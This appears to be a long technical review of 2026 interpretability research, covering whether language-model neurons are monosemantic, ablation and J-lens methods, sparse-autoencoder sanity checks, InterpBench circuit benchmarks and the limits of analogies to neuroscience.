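In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went further and argued that the field had misread its early evidence. Its author, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. One well-known circuit in an image network seemed to hide a car feature among unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that no later neuron read that combination. Almost no neurons in the same network's last layer had been interpretable, but 99 to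 100 per cent were after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

For language models, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. A gated neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, so the two poles may have different jobs. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job and 7 per cent have two related jobs. The remaining 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

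The 90 per cent figure, which Cammarata presents as a rough guide, depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the letters "iy" and the phrase "do it yourself" would probably call them unrelated. The neuron's history explains how it came to respond to both, but a researcher using it to monitor the model would still need to know about both. The figure also depends on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

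### Testing the descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Cammarata's Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested the idea with less reliance on anyone's judgement about what belongs together. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

The researchers first ablated the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, selecting them again on every forward pass. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in the top or bottom 3 per cent of their range.

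They then traced what drove each neuron and what used its output, and grouped these circuits into "modes", each with its own function. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all their effect. Others had more, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare "Tornado" mode.

Finally, they had AI agents describe each neuron and had another language model use the description to predict the neuron's behaviour. The model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95 per cent accuracy when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, since a random passage is unlikely to resemble one that activates a Colorado neuron.

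In a more demanding test, simulation, the second model estimated the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers measured how well these estimates could replace the real values. At high activations, the estimates undid 73 per cent of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most the test could undo. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult if the descriptions only summarised familiar examples.

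### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to what makes a neuron fire and too little to what it contributes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about a password cracker called John the Ripper and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John". An automated description of what activates this neuron did not mention John.

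A neuron's output vector could still promote two unrelated concepts at the same time. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. To read the output vectors, they used a method called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes how it works. Researchers slightly change the residual stream at one layer, record how the final layer's vector moves, and average the results over many positions and prompts. This gives a matrix J for that layer. If w is a neuron's output vector and U is the model's output layer, then:

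token scores = U J w

The logit lens uses U w, so it leaves out what later layers usually do with w. The J-lens includes their average effect, but averaging can hide effects that depend on context. If w raises a token's score by 2 in half the prompts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the J-lens gives that token a score of 0.

The J-lens may also miss much of what models represent. Viswanath, an interpretability researcher, quotes its developers as finding that it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. That figure is for a different model and does not show that the 1 per cent estimate is wrong. But a second contribution would be easy to overlook if it had no clear effect on the choice of words.

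Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so the fact could still be read from them, but no single neuron explained the answer. Each neuron can have a clear role even when the model's behaviour depends on many of them.

Neurons also have some practical uses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The auditing result is encouraging because it comes from testing whether the method can find something hidden.

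### Readable neurons and crowded connections

The case for neurons is compatible with superposition elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where many signals must share limited space, but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that overlapping signals interfere, and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Linsefors also notes that parameter decomposition found fewer working components in the MLPs than there were neurons.

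Researchers at Anthropic disagree about the neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat them as polysemantic. They also point out that even if every unit had a clear meaning, the weights could still contain apparent connections that the model does not use, because units pass information through the residual stream, where their directions overlap.

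Suppose one neuron writes along a direction that overlaps by 0.1 with the direction another neuron reads. If the first has an activation of 5, it adds 0.5 to the second neuron's input. If the two are never active on the same text, this connection makes no difference, but someone reading the weights would still see it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features that went unused across millions of tokens. Making neurons readable would therefore solve only part of the problem of reading a model's wiring diagram.

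### More neurons in larger models

Two replies on the forum LessWrong questioned how far Goodfire's results extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Instead of removing a fixed share of neurons, the study measured how many each model had to keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. These are the results for the four families of models without experts:

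| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell as models got larger in every family, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

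This increase is a good reason not to infer from a falling percentage that larger models are easier to explain. But it does not show that their neurons are less readable, since all 286,000 could have clear functions. Explaining one behaviour may also take far fewer neurons than preserving every prediction. Part of the increase could come from the test itself, because larger models usually have lower losses, which makes 2.9 per cent a smaller absolute allowance.

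The reply also found that Goodfire's 92.2 per cent figure excludes the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs on every token alongside the experts that the router chooses. Tigges and colleagues left this expert intact. If its neurons are counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 per cent to stay within the same limit. The shared expert is also a plausible place for signals that matter at every token, such as position or uncertainty, which a test of sparsity is most likely to miss.

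Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from the router. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on the model Goodfire used, where routing depends less on token identity.

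In the other reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) discusses the texts used to test neurons. A description that works on ordinary text may fail where an explanation would be most useful. The post suggests testing descriptions on nonsense, rare tokens that provoke strange behaviour, system prompts, attempts to bypass safeguards, and prompts that teach the model a new pattern. It also asks whether a neuron's description helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Testing how well the description predicts when the neuron fires does not answer that question.

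### What the 2.9 per cent could contain

A 2.9 per cent rise in average loss could reflect a slight decline everywhere or a severe failure in a few places. If the original loss is 2.0, the average increase is 0.058. If the loss rises by that amount at every token, the model gives each correct token about 94 per cent of its original probability (exp(−0.058) ≈ 0.94). If the whole increase instead falls on one token in a hundred, the loss at those tokens rises by 5.8, and the model gives them about 1/330 of their original probability.

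Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made a related argument about SAEs. Replacing activations with the best SAE reconstructions of the time often made a model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power, even though the rise in loss looked small on the usual linear scale. Bushnaq added that an SAE could miss half, or even 90 per cent, of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. The rise in loss may be quite different for Qwen, but a small percentage clearly needs checking.

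Ranking neurons by activation strength, as Tigges and colleagues did, could also miss important ones. A neuron's effect also depends on the length of its output vector and on what later layers read, so a weakly active neuron with a long output vector could matter more than a strongly active one with a short vector. Many weak activations could also add up to a useful signal, just as a mouse's small movements together accounted for much of its cortical activity. And because the ablation removed all the weak activations at once, some of their effects may have cancelled.

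The test still makes it unlikely that weak MLP activations hold most of what the model needs for ordinary text, at least in the experts that the router chose. It is much weaker evidence about rare abilities. If a model behaves dangerously on one document in a million, removing either the neurons that cause the behaviour or the neurons that normally prevent it would hardly change the model's average loss.

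These studies also measure MLP neurons, so they leave most of the mechanisms in the earlier sections untested. The ablated model still computed its attention patterns, normalised its residual stream and read from its key-value cache. When Claude checked the colour of a banana, much of the comparison happened in the attention scores, so a perfect description of every MLP neuron would not have explained it.

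Researchers could check this by repeating the 92.2 per cent ablation on tasks whose mechanisms they already partly understand, such as adding recalled facts over a row of dots or counting characters in a line. They would need to measure accuracy on each task as well as average loss. If the model still solved the tasks by the same mechanism, that would be much stronger evidence that an explanation can leave out the weak activations. If it failed, they could restore the missing neurons a few at a time to find out which ones the task needed.

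## Whether the inference from brains to models holds

Models of the fly brain predicted many responses without dendrites, astrocytes or neuropeptides, so neuroscience's famous surprises do not show by themselves that serious omissions are common. To use those surprises as evidence about language models, one needs an argument like this:

1. Neuroscientists' standard accounts repeatedly left out mechanisms that turned out to matter.
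2. Neuroscientists left them out largely because their tools revealed some things, such as spikes and synapses, much better than others.
3. Interpretability researchers' accounts also depend on what their tools reveal.
4. Interpretability researchers have therefore probably left out mechanisms that matter.

Past cases can support this conclusion but not prove it. How strongly they support it depends on how often neuroscientists left something out without harm, and on whether omissions in neuroscience and interpretability have the same causes.

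### Unconceived alternatives

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, makes a similar argument about science in general. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals. This works only if they have thought of all the serious rivals, and Stanford argues that they usually have not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he gives an example from mechanics. The evidence available to Aristotle's followers also supported the theories of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet conceived. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. If it has recurred throughout the history of science, we should expect today's theories to have unconceived rivals too.

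One of his main cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity, in which the features of parents directly cause the features of their offspring. Darwin did not consider that something else, the genetic material, might cause both.

The old account of norepinephrine went wrong in much the same way, because most neuroscientists saw no serious alternative to the idea that it acts through receptors on neurons.

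But scientists had already thought of many of the mechanisms that neuroscience's standard accounts left out. Biophysicists had long studied dendrites, and part of the astrocyte pathway had already been published. Other researchers knew of these possibilities but considered them unimportant or too hard to study. Interpretability has omissions of this kind too. For example, attribution graphs leave out how attention patterns form. A known omission is much less troubling than one nobody has thought of, because researchers can test whether it matters.

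### A history made of surprises

The philosopher Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that Stanford's historical cases are a biased sample because they are all theories that scientists later replaced. Nobody can count a current theory as a definite success, since it might have a rival that no one has thought of. Ruhmkorff compares this to estimating how common tigers are when you can never record that a place has none.

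The history of overlooked mechanisms has the same bias. Suppose neuroscientists left 100 kinds of biological detail out of their models and 8 turned out to matter. A book about overlooked mechanisms would describe those 8, so every omission in it would look like a mistake, although only 8 per cent of all the omissions were. If 80 had mattered, the book might still describe the same 8 because they made the best stories.

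Whittington and Dorrell list successful simple models that left out many details without harm. These cases can be weighed against the surprises, but the list is selective in the opposite direction because it favors harmless omissions.

A fairer sample would consist of omissions that researchers listed before anyone knew which would matter. The omissions that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledged in their attribution graphs are a small sample of this kind. Attention patterns turned out to be central on some prompts, normalisation seems to matter more for GPT-2's confidence than for which word it predicts, and nobody yet knows how much distinct computation the errors contain. Three cases are too few to estimate how often such omissions matter, but they are more informative about language models than another famous case from neuroscience would be.

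Ruhmkorff also argues that past failures are evidence of future ones only if there are many plausible ways to be wrong. If there are few, each correction leaves fewer mistakes to make, so a history of corrections is a reason for optimism.

Both situations occur in a transformer. The architecture uses a small, fixed set of known operations, so a method that explains attention scores leaves one fewer to explain. But researchers can group a model's activations into features, or its components into circuits, in a practically unlimited number of ways. Correcting one grouping gives them little evidence about how many others are wrong.

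Other critics of Stanford reply that a scientific community can find alternatives that its individual members miss. How quickly this happens varies a great deal. Neuroscientists took decades to correct the account of norepinephrine, while interpretability researchers began to explain attention patterns within months.

### What a mechanism has to matter for

How many omissions matter depends on what the explanation is for, even when the list of omissions is complete. He et al. use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. In their example, a cash register's problem is adding prices, its algorithm may work in decimal or binary, and its parts may be gears or silicon.

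Suppose a shopkeeper believes the register works in decimal when it actually uses binary fractions. The shopkeeper will predict nearly every total correctly. But binary fractions cannot represent ten cents exactly, so small rounding errors can build up and occasionally put a total off by a cent. The shopkeeper's belief is good enough for checking receipts but can't explain these rare errors.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that no single division of a network into parts is the true one. They would judge a division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and different purposes may call for different divisions. If they are right, researchers cannot say that an explanation leaves out something important without saying what the explanation is for. Not every division is acceptable, though,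 because a particular set of features can still fail to serve its intended purpose.

### Why access changes the argument

The biggest difference between the two fields is that researchers have far more access to artificial networks than to brains. Chris Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial networks. Researchers can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise. They know the strength of every connection, which a connectome does not give, and they can change any neuron or weight. Researchers in different places can also study exactly the same network, whereas no two brains have the same neurons and any one brain is available for only a limited time.

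This removes one cause of neuroscience's surprises, which was that some signals did not show up in the available measurements.

In other cases, though, neuroscientists had the data and set it aside, as they did with mixed-selectivity neurons and the effects of a mouse's movements. Better access would not have prevented these omissions, and interpretability researchers can make the same kind of mistake.

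Olah acknowledges this kind of difficulty in the essay. A neuron that seems to detect dog heads might detect only ears, or something that tends to appear alongside dogs. Researchers can't just write down a few hypotheses and test them, because "we don't know what the space of likely functions" looks like. This is Stanford's problem applied to a single neuron. Olah suggests starting from random noise and adjusting the image until the neuron responds strongly, which can reveal a function nobody had proposed. The method suits images better than text because it relies on tiny changes to the input, which are possible with pixels but not with tokens.

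Researchers with full access to a model still have to choose what to calculate. In activation patching, for example, they replace some activations and see what changes. Hu and colleagues point out that the results can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and score the output. They also say that the study of image networks followed the same course as neuroscience, in that researchers began with single units that responded to recognisable things, then learned that how selectively a unit responded was a poor guide to its importance.

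Interpretability inherited some of this resemblance from neuroscience. The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes interpretability as proposing a kind of connectomics for artificial systems. It quotes Olah and colleagues, who suggested in 2020 treating individual neurons and weights "as being worthy of serious investigation". Because interpretability borrowed these units, its use of them is not independent evidence that neurons and wiring diagrams are natural ways to describe a network, but the borrowing doesn't show that they are wrong either.

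### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Neuroscientists have often wondered whether their methods would work on a machine that people already understand. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagined researchers who scan, probe and damage computers and publish many true findings, but never learn how a computer works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of this experiment.

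Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which has 3,510 transistors. Other people had photographed the chip and reconstructed every connection so accurately that the simulation could run old video games. They could record or change any part of the simulation, and they treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

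They first disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. The remaining 385 were each necessary for only one or two of the games. A researcher might conclude that some of these were specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

That would be a mistake, because the transistors carry out simple operations that are not specific to any game. If a group of transistors performs subtraction, and *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that subtracts while starting, then disabling one of these transistors will stop only *Donkey Kong*. The result is correct and repeatable, but it does not show that the transistor helps with subtraction, and it leads to the wrong prediction for a fourth game that subtracts while starting.

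The other methods also produced findings that were accurate but misleading. A few transistors switched on more often after pixels of a particular brightness, but none of those Jonas and Kording examined was directly involved in setting the brightness. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. A test of which signals helped predict others showed correctly that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which stores the results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall*, however, the test missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

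None of these failures came from an undiscovered part or missing data. Engineers explain the chip using registers, adders and logic gates, each made of several transistors. The methods described single transistors, regions of the chip, or patterns across all of it, and none of this led to the engineers' account. Ba (2025) observes in *Mechanistic Interpretability* that ten years of much better brain recordings have likewise not produced a theory that links neural activity to intelligent behaviour.

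This is a good reply to anyone who thinks full access guarantees understanding, but it is weaker evidence that interpretability will fail. Jonas and Kording used standard methods in a fairly simple way, and they warn against generalising from processors to brains. The games also never got past starting up, so a transistor that seemed unnecessary may have belonged to an operation that no game had used yet. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation.

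Interpretability researchers can usually arrange something like that. They can give a model thousands of addition problems, change one number at a time, and move an activation from one problem to another instead of only deleting it. They also have a reason to take the chip seriously as a test. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, which engineers can reverse-engineer but rarely understand by reading one instruction at a time.

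Jonas and Kording mainly recommended testing methods on complex systems whose workings are already known. Interpretability researchers have since begun to do this.

### Features with known answers

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features. Each feature was active in about one sample in 160, so each sample was a sum of 20 features on average, with varying strengths. Each SAE had room for exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. Nobody knows the right values for these settings on real models.

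Three of the four types of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. The BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of the 3,200. A feature counted as found if the SAE had learned a direction with a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

These results are less contradictory than they seem, because an SAE can roughly reconstruct an activation from the wrong directions. If a reconstruction has the best possible length, the share of variance it explains is roughly the square of its cosine similarity to the true activation. An explained share of 0.67 therefore corresponds to a cosine of about 0.82, or an angle of 35 degrees. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many different combinations can come that close.

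The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features from the same data. It uses exactly 20 features for every sample, whereas BatchTopK uses 20 on average. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the stricter rule allowed fewer wrong solutions. The true features could therefore be recovered from this data, and whether an SAE recovered them depended on a small change in the method.

TopK did less well when some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real text. The most common features now appeared about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent. A researcher comparing the SAEs by explained variance would have had no reason to choose TopK. Nearly all the features the SAEs recovered were common ones, which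 is a serious weakness if the aim is to detect something a model rarely does.

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real models, including Google's Gemma 2 2B, where the true features are unknown. They trained SAEs in which random starting values fixed or restricted either the directions of the features or the patterns of activity that switch them on. Here are their scores beside those of ordinary SAEs:

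| Test | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Because the gaps are small, a good score on these tests is not enough to establish that an SAE has found the model's own features. Ordinary SAEs may still learn something, since one of the restricted versions also had enough freedom to learn a good deal. It required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A direction made of 0.8 times the starting point plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction meets this requirement (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and training can choose the perpendicular direction freely in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions.

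The artificial data are easier for SAEs in one way, because they are sums of separate, independent directions. Real activations also contain related concepts, curves and signals that are always on. An SAE that fails on the artificial data could in principle do better on a real model, but somebody would have to demonstrate it.

### Circuits with known answers

The artificial data contain features but no computation, so to test methods for finding circuits, researchers need a transformer whose algorithm they already know. *Tracr* (2023) provides one by turning a human-readable program into transformer weights. But most of the weights and activations in such a model are zero, and its features do not overlap, so a method that works on it may fail on an ordinary model.

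*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) presents a more realistic set of 86 transformers, each trained to follow a known circuit. During training, each model had to pass the kind of swap test that researchers use for causal abstraction, with its known circuit as the algorithm.

That was not enough to keep computation out of the rest of the model. Suppose the intended circuit correctly calculates 3x + 2, while two spare parts of the model add x and −x, which cancel. The model gives the right answer, and replacing the value in the intended circuit has exactly the right effect, even though the spare parts are also processing the input. Gupta and colleagues therefore also replaced activations in the spare parts and penalised any change in the output. Without this penalty, parts outside the intended circuit sometimes had substantial effects.

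The researchers then tested five automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. A method that removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter did well, and so did one that estimates the effects of removal from gradients averaged over several points. A simpler gradient estimate did poorly. The better methods can recover a good part of a planted circuit, and the researchers could tell which methods to trust because they already knew the circuits.

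Finding a better circuit is of little use if researchers reject it. They usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it preserves the model's output when they replace everything outside it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this score favours the worse of two circuits of the same size. The study used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in ordinary language models, and made rival circuits by swapping some components of a known circuit for others. It counted a circuit as better than its rival if its answers on new prompts agreed more often with the full model's (or, in the task about years, were more often correct).

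The results depended heavily on what the researchers put in place of the missing signals. This table gives the share of pairs of altered circuits in which the worse one had the higher faithfulness score:

| Task | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Completing a later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Completing code documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
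| Completing an acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

When the missing signals were replaced with zeros, the score did slightly worse than chance on the task about years, and the circuits it wrongly favoured were 25.5 percentage points less accurate on average. In one InterpBench model, it also misjudged 71.7 per cent of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one.

Geng and colleagues also used signals from another prompt to decide which circuit was better, so the other two columns partly reflect disagreement between two kinds of replacement. The first column avoids this problem, and its error rates are fairly low. Those rates rose to between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent when the circuits came from automatic search methods on the same four tasks, which is closer to how researchers use the score.

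This probably happens because the remaining components receive inputs they would not normally get. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent cases, the ranking became correct in 96. A circuit can therefore score well because it still works with the replacement signals, even if it is a worse account of how the model normally works.

InterpBench's developers assigned each step of a circuit to one or more whole attention heads or MLP layers. The benchmark can therefore show whether a method finds the right components, but not whether components are the right units, a limitation that matters for the comparison with brains. Each model also performs only one task, so it has too few features to show superposition. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary model.

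A more direct test would be to build the mechanisms suggested by neuroscience into models. One model might make a comparison inside its attention scores, another might adjust its confidence through normalisation, and a third might spread one step over several heads. Researchers who did not know which mechanism each model contained would then try to explain how the model worked. If their usual methods found these mechanisms about as often as ordinary circuits, the history of neuroscience would give little reason to worry about missing them.

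### Unknown parts or badly chosen units

The argument at the start could support two conclusions. One is that language models contain undiscovered kinds of parts, as brains contained signalling routes that the wiring diagram did not show. I do not think this holds for a model whose weights are available, because its code and weights describe it completely.

The other conclusion is that researchers who choose their units in advance can get good scores while misdescribing the computation. It holds up much better and hardly depends on evidence from brains. The microprocessor had no hidden parts, but its transistors were still a poor guide to how it worked. Three types of SAE explained two-thirds of the variance in a dataset while missing almost all of its true features.

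We can use neuroscience to choose where to look, such as in the control of connections, in shared settings, or in activity that averaging hides, but not to estimate how often a search there will succeed. TopK's near-perfect result on the simpler data also gives us reason not to assume that every set of units chosen in advance is wrong. It makes sense to explain the same behaviour with two kinds of units, such as neurons and SAE features, and see which explanation better predicts what the model does on new inputs.

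The argument that models have no unknown parts also applies only to people with full access. Outside researchers cannot read the weights of Claude or GPT, so their position is closer to a neuroscientist's. A channel they do not know about could affect what they observe.
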